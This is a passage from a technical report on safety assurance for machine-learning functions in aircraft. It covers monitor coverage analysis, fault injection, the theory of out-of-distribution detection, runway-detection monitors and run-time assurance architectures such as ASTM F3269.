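The figure of 300,000 test cases assumes that a dangerous input occurs once in 100 flight hours, but the true rate for a new camera function is unknown. If one occurs every hour, the detector can miss at most one in ten million, and the tests need 30 million cases. If one occurs every 10,000 hours, 3,000 cases are enough.

Estimates of how often an event occurs can differ widely even when engineers agree on what the event is. The FAA's two figures for how often a flight needs a stall warning differ by a factor of 2,500. For neural networks, which conditions are dangerous depends on the network and may change when developers retrain it. For example, fog that one network can handle may cause another to miss the runway.

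Cima and colleagues say that an incomplete description of the operating conditions is one of the most common pitfalls in real machine-learning applications. In an internal demonstration, an aircraft-detection network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. Before that demonstration, an engineer estimating the rate of difficult inputs from recorded flights would have had no reason to count traffic cones.

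Engineers could instead look for every error the network makes in recorded flights, but they would need the correct answer for each image. They can't use the OOD detector to count the dangerous inputs, because it would leave out the ones it misses. The rate of dangerous inputs would also vary with the route and the season. Pai warns that a network's miss probability can change if its inputs drift, so a failure probability applies only while the distribution of inputs stays stable.

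The rate of dangerous inputs also determines how many alarms are correct. Kaakai and Raffi report that LNE, an independent French laboratory, tested simple image-quality monitors for a network that inspects welds in a Renault factory. The tests used 11,000 images with different amounts of blur and poor lighting. The monitors caught 90 to 100% of the badly degraded images, and 68 to 79% of their alarms were correct.

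Those percentages of correct alarms apply only to the mix of images in the test. In the vertical blur test, the monitor caught 90% of the badly degraded images, and 68% of its alarms were correct. If half the images in that test were badly degraded, the monitor must have rejected about 42% of the good ones. With the same rates in service, if only one image in 1,000 were badly degraded, about one alarm in 470 would be genuine.

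## Evidence that a monitor covers the faults that matter

The sensor in the earlier fault-tree example needs a monitor that catches at least 999 of every 1,000 faults. Engineers usually support a coverage figure like this with a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways the sensor can fail, estimate how often each happens, and identify the check that should catch it.

### Working out a coverage figure

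The table applies the method to one of three channels that measure the same quantity. The channel fails 100 times per million hours. The rates and missed shares are illustrative.

| Failure | Failures per million hours | Main check | Share missed | Misses per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of signal | 50 | Timer for missing samples | 0.01% | 0.005 |
| Stuck value | 15 | Stuck-value check and comparison | 0.1% | 0.015 |
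| Bias (constant error) | 10 | Comparison with other channels | 0.1% | 0.010 |
| Drift | 10 | Comparison with other channels | 0.1% | 0.010 |
| Excess noise | 7 | Rate check | 0.1% | 0.007 |
| Spikes | 5 | Rate check | 0.8% | 0.040 |
| Oscillation | 3 | Comparison with other channels | 0.1% | 0.003 |
| Total | 100 | | 0.09% | 0.090 |

The monitor detects 99.91% of failures. Undetected wrong data occurs 9 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, just below the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous failures.

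The result depends on the failure rates as well as the checks. Spikes cause 5% of the failures but 44% of the misses. If spikes were twice as common, the monitor would miss 0.13 failures per million hours and exceed the limit.

The coverage claim also depends on the list of failures being complete. The remaining margin is 0.01 misses per million hours. If engineers left out a failure that the monitor never catches, it would have to occur no more than once in 100 million hours to stay within that margin. Few sensors have enough service history to show a rate that low directly, so engineers also argue from how the sensor works.

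### Fault injection

Engineers first predict the share of each failure that the monitor will miss, then test the prediction by fault injection, creating the failure on purpose and checking whether the monitor catches it. They can add errors to recorded signals, disconnect wires on a ground rig, or corrupt values in a simulator. Confirming a missed share of at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 injections without a miss. The injected faults should differ in size, starting time and flight condition, because a bias of 5 knots, for example, is much harder to catch than one of 50.

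Researchers also inject faults to test learned detectors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes a framework for testing detectors that protect software agents trained by trial and error. The framework can add anomalies to a stored run, or disturb a live run and compare it with a matching clean one. Tests on stored runs take little compute and are easy to repeat, but the rest of the recording doesn't change in response to a false value. In a live flight simulation, a false airspeed could make the autopilot change the thrust, which would alter the other signals the monitor uses.

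Researchers can add new kinds of anomaly to the framework, but as with any injection test, the results cover only the faults that somebody thought to inject.

### The argument against learned detectors

That limitation is the basis of a common argument that OOD detectors can't have the same evidence behind them as sensor monitors:

1. A coverage figure needs a list of faults, with a rate for each.
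2. Sensor hardware has a finite list of faults.
3. Unfamiliar inputs have no such list.
4. Therefore, a learned detector cannot show coverage in the sense that a sensor monitor can.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe the same difficulty more generally in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Traditional safety assurance needs most of the safety knowledge in advance, but autonomous systems operate in places that their designers may not have fully specified. Dario and colleagues say that traditional monitors work well when engineers can measure the state of the system and its surroundings, and can identify the hazards and express them formally.

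The argument is partly right, but each of its premises is too strong.

### Coverage without a list

If engineers have a random sample of the dangerous inputs that occur in service, they can estimate the detector's coverage from the share it catches, without listing the kinds of dangerous input.

Random sampling also limits how much unknown scenes can distort the estimated error rate. If a scene occurs on one approach in 100,000, a test of 3,000 random approaches has a 97% chance of missing it. But that scene can cause an error on at most one approach in 100,000, so missing it barely changes the estimate.

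Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, propose requirements for the inputs that a detector accepts, so engineers need not list everything it should reject. Every accepted input should lie within the human-specified operating domain, and the network should be certain about its answer for that input. Engineers can test the two requirements separately, using statistical hypothesis tests on sampled data. It may then be enough to show that the network's error rate on accepted inputs is below a set limit. A detector that rejected everything would meet these requirements, so engineers would also need a limit on false alarms.

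Cheng and colleagues discuss three practical problems with this approach:

- **Finding a sample.** They suggest using everything that a fleet records over a long period, such as a year, including data from outside the operating domain. Carmakers could do this by first selling a camera system as a driver-assistance feature, which people use in all conditions.
- **Judging certainty.** A network's own confidence can be too high. Engineers could instead check whether its answer is correct and whether it stays the same after small random changes to the image.
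- **Limits that an image doesn't show.** If a system may operate only in Munich, a typical detector is unlikely to distinguish images of Munich from images of other German cities. Cheng and colleagues recommend defining the domain by visible features, such as weather.

They also warn against relying on expected calibration error, a common measure of how closely a network's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Good calibration does not directly show that a system is safe.

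The main drawback of sampling is the number of inputs it requires. The earlier example needed about 300,000 independent dangerous inputs to show a sufficiently low miss rate. A fault list makes testing easier because engineers can inject rare faults instead of waiting for them. For example, they can inject 3,000 stuck values in a simulator, then weight the result by how often stuck values occur in service.

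### Measuring whether the data match service

A sample is useful only if it resembles the inputs the aircraft will receive. Engineers therefore want data that are complete, containing every relevant kind of input, and representative, containing each kind in realistic proportions.

In a two-year research project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested ways of measuring completeness and representativeness (*MLEAP*, final report, 2024). They identified more than 15 factors that affect these properties and reviewed more than 80 references. They tried the most promising methods on small data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks, including finding damage in photographs of aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

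None of the methods that Galibert and colleagues tested could isolate even some of the factors, and none was good enough to use alone. The tests on speech data gave no helpful results. The researchers conclude that the methods "remain fuzzy" and need rigorous expert analysis, although they help to structure an assessment.

One recommended approach is to use the operational design domain to decide which data to collect, and then use the trained model's behaviour to find gaps and biases. This is a sensible way to improve a data set, but it doesn't produce a probability that engineers could put into a fault tree. Sampling can replace a fault list in principle, but engineers can't yet measure how well a sample of images represents the conditions in service.

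### A failure that nobody had tested

Lists of sensor faults can be incomplete too. On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing out of Perth, Australia. At about 38,000 feet, the captain's display showed the aircraft near its overspeed and stall limits at the same time. The aircraft pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The crew disconnected the autopilot and later landed safely in Perth.

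According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the ADIRU was sending wrong acceleration values. The 777 has one ADIRU with redundant parts inside it, including six accelerometers, and a separate backup unit. The problem developed in three steps:

1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began producing wrong, high values. The ADIRU stopped using it. Most failed accelerometers produce zero instead.
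2. The aircraft's systems kept a record of the failure, but the ADIRU's software did not check it at start-up. After the power had been switched off and on again, the software no longer recognised accelerometer 5 as faulty.
3. On the 2005 flight, accelerometer 6 failed. The software stopped using it but brought accelerometer 5 back into the calculations for the flight controls.

An FMEA could easily have listed a high reading from one accelerometer. The ADIRU had handled that fault correctly for four years. The tests did not include the sequence of a high-value failure, a restart and a second failure. The manufacturer searched its service records and found four other ADIRUs of this type with two failed accelerometers but no reports of wrong outputs, so the service record would have looked reassuring.

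The number of sequences grows quickly. If each of the six accelerometers can fail in the seven ways listed in the table, there are 42 single failures, 1,470 ordered pairs of failures in different accelerometers, and 2,940 cases if the power may or may not be switched off between the two failures. A simulator could run all of these, but the engineers would first have to think to include a restart. The designers of the A330 involved in Qantas flight 72 had similarly not considered repeated spikes.

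Evidence of coverage can also become outdated. The error was in every version of the 777's ADIRU software, but other functions in version 3 suppressed its effects. Version 4, released in 1998, changed those functions to make repairs easier and exposed the error again.

*The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* uses the flight as an example of failure masking, in which redundancy hides one fault until another occurs. The 777's ADIRU could keep working with a failed part, so airlines could leave the unit in the aircraft.

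One general check did reduce the severity of the upset. The flight control computers used a middle-value selection that included accelerations from the backup unit. Analysis and tests during development had indicated that the wrong outputs this check was meant to limit could not occur, but Boeing kept it anyway.

The check worked because a comparison can catch a fault without knowing its cause. A single measured value can only be missing, late or wrong, so engineers can list the effects of faults on it fairly completely even if their list of causes has gaps. For the 777, the manufacturer then added tests of the missing kind of sequence, in which it made several internal parts fail, switched the power off and on, and checked the outputs.

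### Partial lists for images

Engineers can list some unfamiliar inputs in advance. A camera is hardware, and they can analyse its failures much as they analyse the failures of other sensors. Its image can disappear, freeze, lose focus, become too dark or bright, or contain dead pixels. Dirt or water can cover the lens.

Machine-learning researchers have similar lists, called corruption suites. One of the best known, ImageNet-C, appeared in 2019 and applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs, including noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five strengths. That makes 75 repeatable tests, but the suite contains no estimate of how often an aircraft camera would meet each condition.

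Kaakai and Raffi's weld-inspection test shows how such a list can produce a partial coverage figure. They chose to monitor blur and brightness after studying the factory's operating conditions with Renault. They then degraded images to find where the network's performance fell sharply, and set the monitor's limits there.

| Image fault | Badly degraded images caught |
|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 90% |
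| Horizontal motion blur | 96% |
| Too dark | 99% |
| Too bright | 100% |

If all four faults were equally common, the monitor's coverage would be about 96%. If vertical blur caused 90% of the problems, coverage would be about 91%. A usable figure therefore requires data on how often each fault occurs in service, as well as test results. Kaakai and Raffi also point out that no list of anomalies specific to AI has become a standard reference.

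Scenes are harder to list than camera faults. Galibert and colleagues describe changes at several levels, from individual pixels to objects, whole scenes and sequences of events. Hodge and colleagues group the causes of covariate shift into system faults, environmental changes and biased sampling. These categories help engineers look for hazards in the operating domain, but they don't identify the specific hazards. For example, biased sampling includes conditions that are too dangerous or expensive to record, and these have the least data.

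*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) explains that a finite training set generally cannot include every feasible picture of a runway during an approach, so the network may make unforeseen errors on new pictures.

Some faults don't correspond to a recognisable kind of image. Dario and colleagues note that the inputs that trigger a development fault are difficult to find, especially if they look ordinary. For example, engineers might know that some training images had wrong labels but not know which new images would cause the network to fail.

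### What the learnability theorems prove

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper. It examines mathematically whether a training method that sees only familiar examples can approach the best possible performance as the number of examples grows. OOD detection is "learnable" only if this happens for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The results include the case where designers place no limits on unfamiliar inputs.

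They prove that it is impossible if every combination is permitted. Suppose each input is a single number, familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half the inputs in service are unfamiliar. Consider two possibilities:

- The unfamiliar inputs are all between 20 and 30. The best detector accepts everything from 0 to 10 and makes no errors.
- The unfamiliar inputs are all between 4 and 5. The best detector rejects that range, which also rejects a tenth of the familiar inputs, so it is wrong 5% of the time.

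The training examples are the same in both cases, so the method has no basis for choosing between the two detectors, and adding more familiar examples would not help. If it accepts the range from 4 to 5, it will be wrong half the time in the second case, but rejecting the range will cause unnecessary errors in the first.

This example depends on overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors of limited complexity, learning can also be impossible without overlap. A finite training set always leaves gaps between examples, and a detector can't determine from that set whether a gap contains some familiar inputs or only unfamiliar ones.

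*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this second result. It shows that learning remains impossible even with no limit on the detector's complexity, and even if the number of examples needed can vary from case to case.

Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm", which fits the earlier benchmark results. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for designing and evaluating monitors, also describes OOD detection methods as inconsistent across datasets.

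The theorems concern guarantees over all permitted cases, including ones that may never occur, so they do not imply that every detector will perform badly on an aircraft. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties.

### Conditions under which guarantees return

Designers can recover a guarantee by making assumptions about the inputs. The table summarises the main results from Garov and Chaudhuri.

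| Assumption | Is learning possible? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | Not in general |
| They are separated by more than a known distance | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the probability density of one group varies smoothly | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a region without dents | Not with two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar inputs also have a probability density | Yes, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every case |

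In the second and third rows, the same number of examples is enough for every case if the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size.

If unfamiliar inputs are always more than a known distance τ from familiar ones, a simple detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject everything else. As long as the assumption holds, the detector never accepts an unfamiliar input. Its only errors are false alarms, which become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

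However, the number of examples needed can be very large. Covering a square with sides of 10τ takes at least 32 examples, and covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of the same length takes at least 3.9 billion. Real images may occupy a much smaller part of the space, but engineers would have to show that.

The assumption may also be false, because fog thickens gradually and there is no natural gap between clear images and foggy ones. Designers could create a gap by requiring the detector to reject only dense fog and making no promise about light haze, but they would still need a distance measure that reliably placed all dense fog beyond τ. Fang and colleagues find that OOD detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. A kitchen photograph fits that description better than an image of a slightly unusual runway.

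Fang and colleagues also prove that fully connected neural networks can learn to separate non-overlapping inputs if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a 512 by 512 pixel colour image has 256^786,432 possible versions, so the result helps little in practice.

Another of their conditions is closer to an FMEA. If the familiar data come from a finite set of distributions, learning is possible exactly when a single detector can be close to the best on familiar inputs and on every permitted kind of unfamiliar input at once. To check this, designers have to state which kinds of unfamiliar input they permit, but they don't need to list every image.

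### The share of inputs left off the list

Engineers can give a coverage figure for a learned detector on listed faults, such as a blurred lens or dense fog, but its coverage of all dangerous inputs also depends on how many are missing from the list.

Suppose listed conditions account for 90% of the dangerous inputs to a runway finder, and the detector catches 99.9% of them. If it also catches half of the rest, its total coverage is 94.9%. Catching every listed input would raise that only to 95%. To demonstrate 99.9% coverage, the designers would have to show that the unlisted inputs the detector misses make up less than 0.1% of all dangerous inputs.

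The sensor monitor has to meet the same standard. In the FMEA example, unlisted failures that the monitor misses could make up at most 0.01% of the total. Engineers can support that claim with the physics of the sensor, comparisons that detect errors whatever their cause, and records from many flights. The designers of a new camera function have much less evidence of this kind.

Engineers can gather more evidence during service. Hodge and colleagues recommend that a system keep checking its safety requirements in operation and log any violations that would invalidate its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe. The log would help engineers add new conditions to the list, although it would omit inputs that the detector missed.

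## Monitoring inputs compared with monitoring outputs

An unfamiliar input is dangerous only if the network gives a wrong answer, and a wrong answer to a familiar input is just as dangerous. Designers can therefore put a monitor before the network to check the input, or after it to check the answer or what the aircraft does with it.

### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the model scope of a network f as the set of inputs that it gets right:

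D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the true answer. Two networks trained on the same images share a training distribution but usually have different scopes, so a monitor that works well for one may work poorly for the other.

An input can be unlike the training data and still be within the model's scope. Guérin and colleagues brightened a classifier's test photographs in steps, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. It isn't clear at which step the images became out-of-distribution. A detector that rejected every image from the first brightening step would have discarded about four right answers for every wrong one.

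A familiar input can also be outside the scope. The same classifier misclassified 6% of the original photographs, and a perfect OOD detector would accept all of those.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector using labels that marked which images were unfamiliar. They tested it on 27 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar image sets with two network designs. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the images were familiar but had been blurred, brightened or altered to fool the network.

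These shares depend on the mix of images. Suppose a test has 10,000 familiar images, with a 6% error rate, and 10,000 images of new objects, which the network always gets wrong. A perfect OOD detector flags only the new objects, so it misses 600 of the 10,600 errors, or about 6%. If only 100 images show new objects, it misses 600 of 700 errors, or 86%. New objects should be rare in service, so most errors there could be on familiar inputs.

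The same detector scores can be used to flag unfamiliar inputs or errors, but the best detector for one may not be the best for the other. In a comparison of six detectors, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, though this was not apparent from its results on unfamiliar images. It draws boxes around the feature values of the training images and rejects anything outside them. Guérin and colleagues raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% by leaving out training images that the network got wrong, and about 68% of its rejections were still correct. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges monitors by model scope and notes that training sets often contain images that the network gets wrong.

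Judging a monitor by how well it catches the model's errors requires test images with known answers, and the result holds only for similar images. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend also testing on unfamiliar images.

### Three monitors on the runway finder

Dario and colleagues tested both approaches on their runway finder, with three monitors in series:

1. The **ODD monitor** checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the landing ranges. It doesn't check the weather, because the data set has no weather records.
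2. The **OOD monitor** measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and edges of the image, and rejects it if any value is too extreme compared with the training images.
3. The **model-scope monitor** runs after the network. It examines the network's last internal values for each runway box it draws, and rejects them if they fall outside the ranges that correct training detections produced.

The researchers counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew any incorrect box. They measured three shares of all 2,212 test images: safety gain (wrong and rejected), residual hazard (wrong and accepted), and availability cost (right and rejected).

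| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| ODD and model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| OOD and model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

With all three monitors, the system rejected 48% of the wrong images but also 39% of the right ones. It accepted 59.2% of all images, and about 18% of those were wrong, compared with 20% without monitors.

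Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of the images and achieved a safety gain of 9.7%. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have given a gain of 8.2%.

The ODD monitor rejected 23% of the images the network got wrong and 20% of those it got right, so it hardly distinguished between them. The network was wrong on about 22% of the images outside the landing ranges and 20% of those inside. This is surprising because Dario and colleagues had removed the 36% of the original training images that fell outside those ranges, so the network never trained on such positions. Similar limits helped much more on the German Aerospace Center's drone flights, but those flights broke the limits by wide margins.

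The OOD monitor did no better, rejecting 20% of the images the model got wrong and 19% of those it got right. If it cut off the most extreme 1% of training values for each property, as in the paper's example, it should have rejected at most 4% of images like the training set, but it rejected 19% of the test images. The training images show only 22 runways, and the 79 test runways probably have more varied surroundings.

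The model-scope monitor was the only one clearly able to detect errors. It rejected 20% of the images the model got wrong and 8% of those it got right.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. However, monitors that rejected images independently at random would also overlap little. The researchers acknowledge that the monitors reject too many good images for a safety-critical system. Their monitors were deliberately simple and judged each image separately, so these figures don't show what a better design could achieve.

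### The same monitors on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths, which gave 33,180 images. The corruptions don't change the recorded position and attitude, so the ODD monitor cannot detect them. The table gives the results at medium strength, as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Wrong without a monitor | OOD monitor: wrong and accepted | OOD monitor: right and rejected | Model-scope monitor: wrong and accepted | Model-scope monitor: right and rejected |
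|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 45.1% | 0.5% | 53.7% | 32.3% | 9.0% |
| Defocus blur | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 11.6% |
| Fog | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% | 8.6% |
| Frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 60.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 56.3% | 14.6% |

With defocus blur or noise, the OOD monitor accepted none of the images that the network got wrong, but only because it rejected every image. It also succeeded in fog, but it rejected about four-fifths of the images that the network got right. Even with the weakest noise, it rejected almost every image, although the network still got 68% of them right.

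The monitor failed to detect medium-strength frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. It rejected 19% of these images, the same share as for clean ones, although the network's error rate had nearly doubled. The four image properties evidently change little under this corruption until it becomes severe.

The model-scope monitor was much weaker on corrupted images than on clean ones. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor missed the error on 77% of all images. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the network's own internal values, which the corruption also disturbs. It may also have had nothing to check on many of these images, because it examines only the boxes the network draws.

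They therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the model-scope monitor on the rest. They consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare. This reasoning is more convincing for a broken lens than for a slightly bright image. At the weakest brightness setting, the network was right on 72% of images, and the OOD monitor rejected about four-fifths of the images the network got right.

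### Looking inside the network

Valentin and colleagues monitor a stage between the network's input and output. The network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. They express these descriptions as combinations of 512 recurring patterns, then sort the patterns by whether they behave the same way across images from two simulators and two satellite sources. The consistent patterns probably represent features of the runway, such as its edges and markings, and the others probably represent style, such as haze or colour.

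The monitor rejects a prediction if too few of the useful patterns are active. It needs only 34 of the 512 patterns, and 78% of those 34 belong to the runway group. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set made from runway images. Valentin and colleagues also call this out-of-model-scope detection, but they mean detecting that the network has not found the features it needs. A network can find the right features and still place a corner two pixels off, so this check can miss errors that Guérin and colleagues count.

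### Checking the answer against the runway's shape

A runway is a rectangle of known size, so a computer can test whether the corners that a network reports could belong to it. Valentin and colleagues mention earlier landing systems with such geometric checks. In a version from 2025, the network also predicts a standard deviation σ for each of the eight image coordinates of the four corners. The test works like integrity monitoring in a satellite receiver. The computer finds the camera position and attitude that best fit the coordinates, divides each remaining difference by its σ, and adds up the squares of the results. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the computer rejects the answer.

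Position and attitude have six unknowns, so eight coordinates leave two redundant measurements, as do six satellites with four unknowns. If the errors are independent and Gaussian and the predicted σ is right, the same threshold of 23 gives one false alarm in 100,000 images.

With only two spare coordinates, the test is not very sensitive. The fitted position absorbs about three-quarters of the squared error in a typical coordinate. Without noise, an error in one coordinate would have to be about 9.6σ to reach the threshold. If the inertial system supplies the attitude, only three unknowns remain, and an error of about 7σ reaches the threshold that gives the same false alarm rate.

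The test also can't detect errors that fit the runway's shape. If the network finds a parallel runway of the same size, the corners fit perfectly but the computed position is wrong. The predicted σ is also a weak point because it comes from the network. If an unfamiliar image makes the network output a σ four times too large, the sum is 16 times too small.

A different approach adds a safety margin to the network's output. Dario and colleagues list conformal prediction among the methods for estimating uncertainty, and cite a 2025 paper by Zouzou, Ducoffe and colleagues, *Robust vision-based runway detection through conformal prediction and conformal map*, that applies it to runways. In the simplest form of the method, developers run the network on, for example, 999 held-out images and record how far each predicted box would have to expand to contain the whole runway. They use the 950th smallest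 distance as the margin, and the system expands every new box by that amount. The expanded box then contains the runway on at least 95% of images, provided the new images are exchangeable with the held-out ones.

If the margin is 3 pixels on each side, a distant runway 10 pixels wide gets a box 16 pixels wide, which may be too imprecise for landing. A fixed margin is also the same for good and bad images, although developers can instead make the margin depend on the size of the box or on a predicted uncertainty. Adding a margin doesn't help when the network misses the runway, because there is no box to expand.

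### Run-time assurance

When a monitor rejects the network's answer, the system needs a fallback, which a run-time assurance architecture provides. Researchers proposed an early form in 1998, the simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller protects a more capable one. The current standard is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the international standards organisation ASTM wrote mainly for unmanned aircraft.

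The architecture has four main parts:

- The **complex function** is any function that developers have not assured to aviation standards, such as a neural network. It normally supplies the output.
- The **safety monitor** watches the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both.
- The **switch** selects which function's output the aircraft uses, on the monitor's command.
- The **recovery function** is a trusted alternative that keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

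An input manager also checks incoming data before the trusted parts use them, with range checks and comparisons like those in conventional sensor monitoring.

The designer sets two limits. The outer one marks the edge of safe behaviour, and the system has failed if the aircraft crosses it. The inner one triggers the switch to the recovery function. The gap between them must leave enough time to detect the problem, switch over and complete the recovery. After a switch, the aircraft may return inside the inner limit, where the complex function resumes control, or it may stay between the two limits under the recovery function.

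ASTM defines the system's coverage as the operating points where both a monitor and a recovery function work:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

D_RF is the set of points where at least one recovery function is available, and D_M is the set where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour. If a monitor works at heights up to 50 m and the recovery function needs at least 30 m, together they cover heights from 30 to 50 m. Designers must not use the system outside that range. At 20 m, even a perfect monitor would not help, because the recovery function is unavailable.

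The standard advises designers to choose a trigger limit that gives an acceptable false alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching back and forth. It also says that the trusted parts need the assurance level that the safety assessment requires.

ASTM gives the example of a system on US Air Force F-16 fighters in which the complex function is the pilot. The pilot flies normally until a collision with the ground is imminent. An autopilot then takes over, performs a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain.

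### Monitoring a taxiing aircraft

Taxiing is a convenient test for this architecture because the aircraft can stop. According to *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), one of the main safety goals is to avoid runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the paved surface.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a system from the avionics company Collins Aerospace in which a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images. Collins Aerospace built it on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, with some of the funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance:

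- A satellite monitor adds up the velocity from GPS and is the preferred source.
- A vision monitor finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also uses it to correct the GPS estimate.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations when the other two are unavailable.

The monitors must be used together because errors accumulate. Over one minute, a constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s produces a position error of 3 m, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 18 m.

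The system predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. An aircraft taxiing at 10 m/s with its heading 5° off the centreline, and braking at 2 m/s², needs 25 m to stop and drifts 2.2 m sideways. At 5 m/s, it needs 6.25 m and drifts about half a metre. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and reduces unnecessary stops on the runway.

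A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. Cofer uses it to help decide when the system may return to normal operation after slowing or stopping. If this monitor wrongly accepts an image, the three position monitors can still intervene, so it can be less reliable than a detector that works alone.

In one demonstration, a network trained only on morning images ran at four in the afternoon. In another, a network trained only on afternoon images ran at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both. These runs show that the mechanism works, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

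Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because GPS and edge detection measure the same distance that the network estimates. There may be no simpler source of the information needed to detect people on a landing site.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, extends the architecture to two networks that both estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. One network performs well overall but has a small bias on one side of the centreline. The other does better there but much worse far out on the opposite side. He and Schumann simulate many runs, each taking about three minutes, to find out where each network performs well, and they base the monitor's rules on the results. If the active network fails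 a requirement, the monitor switches to the other, and if neither is good enough, it switches to a trusted fallback. The switch can be gradual to avoid a sudden movement, and the rules prevent repeated switching.

The complete system performed satisfactorily in simulation with either network because the steering controller tolerated the errors. A monitor that compared each output with the true distance would have reported errors that never endangered the aircraft.

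### What each position can detect

The table compares the monitors by where they are in the chain from camera to aircraft.

| Monitor | Earliest warning | Reference it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions (ODD) | Before the network runs, and sometimes before the aircraft leaves its limits | Written limits and trustworthy flight data | Errors inside the limits |
| Input image (OOD) | Before the network runs | Training images | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
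| Internal values (model scope) | During or just after the network's calculation | Values from training images that it got right | Errors with normal internal values, and often objects it never found |
| Output geometry | After each answer | The runway's shape and the predicted uncertainty | Wrong answers that fit the shape |
| Aircraft state | When the aircraft is about to leave safe limits | Independent measurements of its position and motion | Errors that also affect those measurements |

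Suppose afternoon shadows make a network steer the aircraft away from the centreline at 0.5 m/s. An image monitor could reject the first such image within a tenth of a second. A state monitor that triggers 3 m from the centreline would take six seconds to respond if it didn't predict the aircraft's path. But the image monitor might also reject every other image with long shadows, including ones the network handles correctly. Monitoring a signal closer to the aircraft's behaviour reduces these false alarms but leaves less time to recover.

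Like a comparison between redundant sensors, output and state monitors can detect an error whatever its cause, so they also do not need a list of unfamiliar inputs. They can likewise miss an error that affects both sides of the comparison, as may happen when the reference and the network use the same camera.

### When there is no safe recovery

A monitor that rejects a network's output in flight may leave the aircraft without a safe alternative, because the aircraft can't stop as it could on a taxiway. This problem is greatest when engineers want to learn a function from data because no conventional function can do the task.

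Designers can restrict the learned function to conditions in which a recovery exists. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the recovery function must work safely throughout the complex function's operating range. Where it doesn't, designers must add another monitor or recovery function, or forbid operation. This restriction keeps the safety argument sound, but it may exclude the conditions in which the learned function would be most useful.

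Some functions have a safe recovery in flight. The F-16's automatic recovery is one example. For collision avoidance, Cofer describes a design with a conventional avoidance function alongside the network. An aircraft on approach can climb away and try again, but that takes time and fuel, and the pilots then need another way to land.

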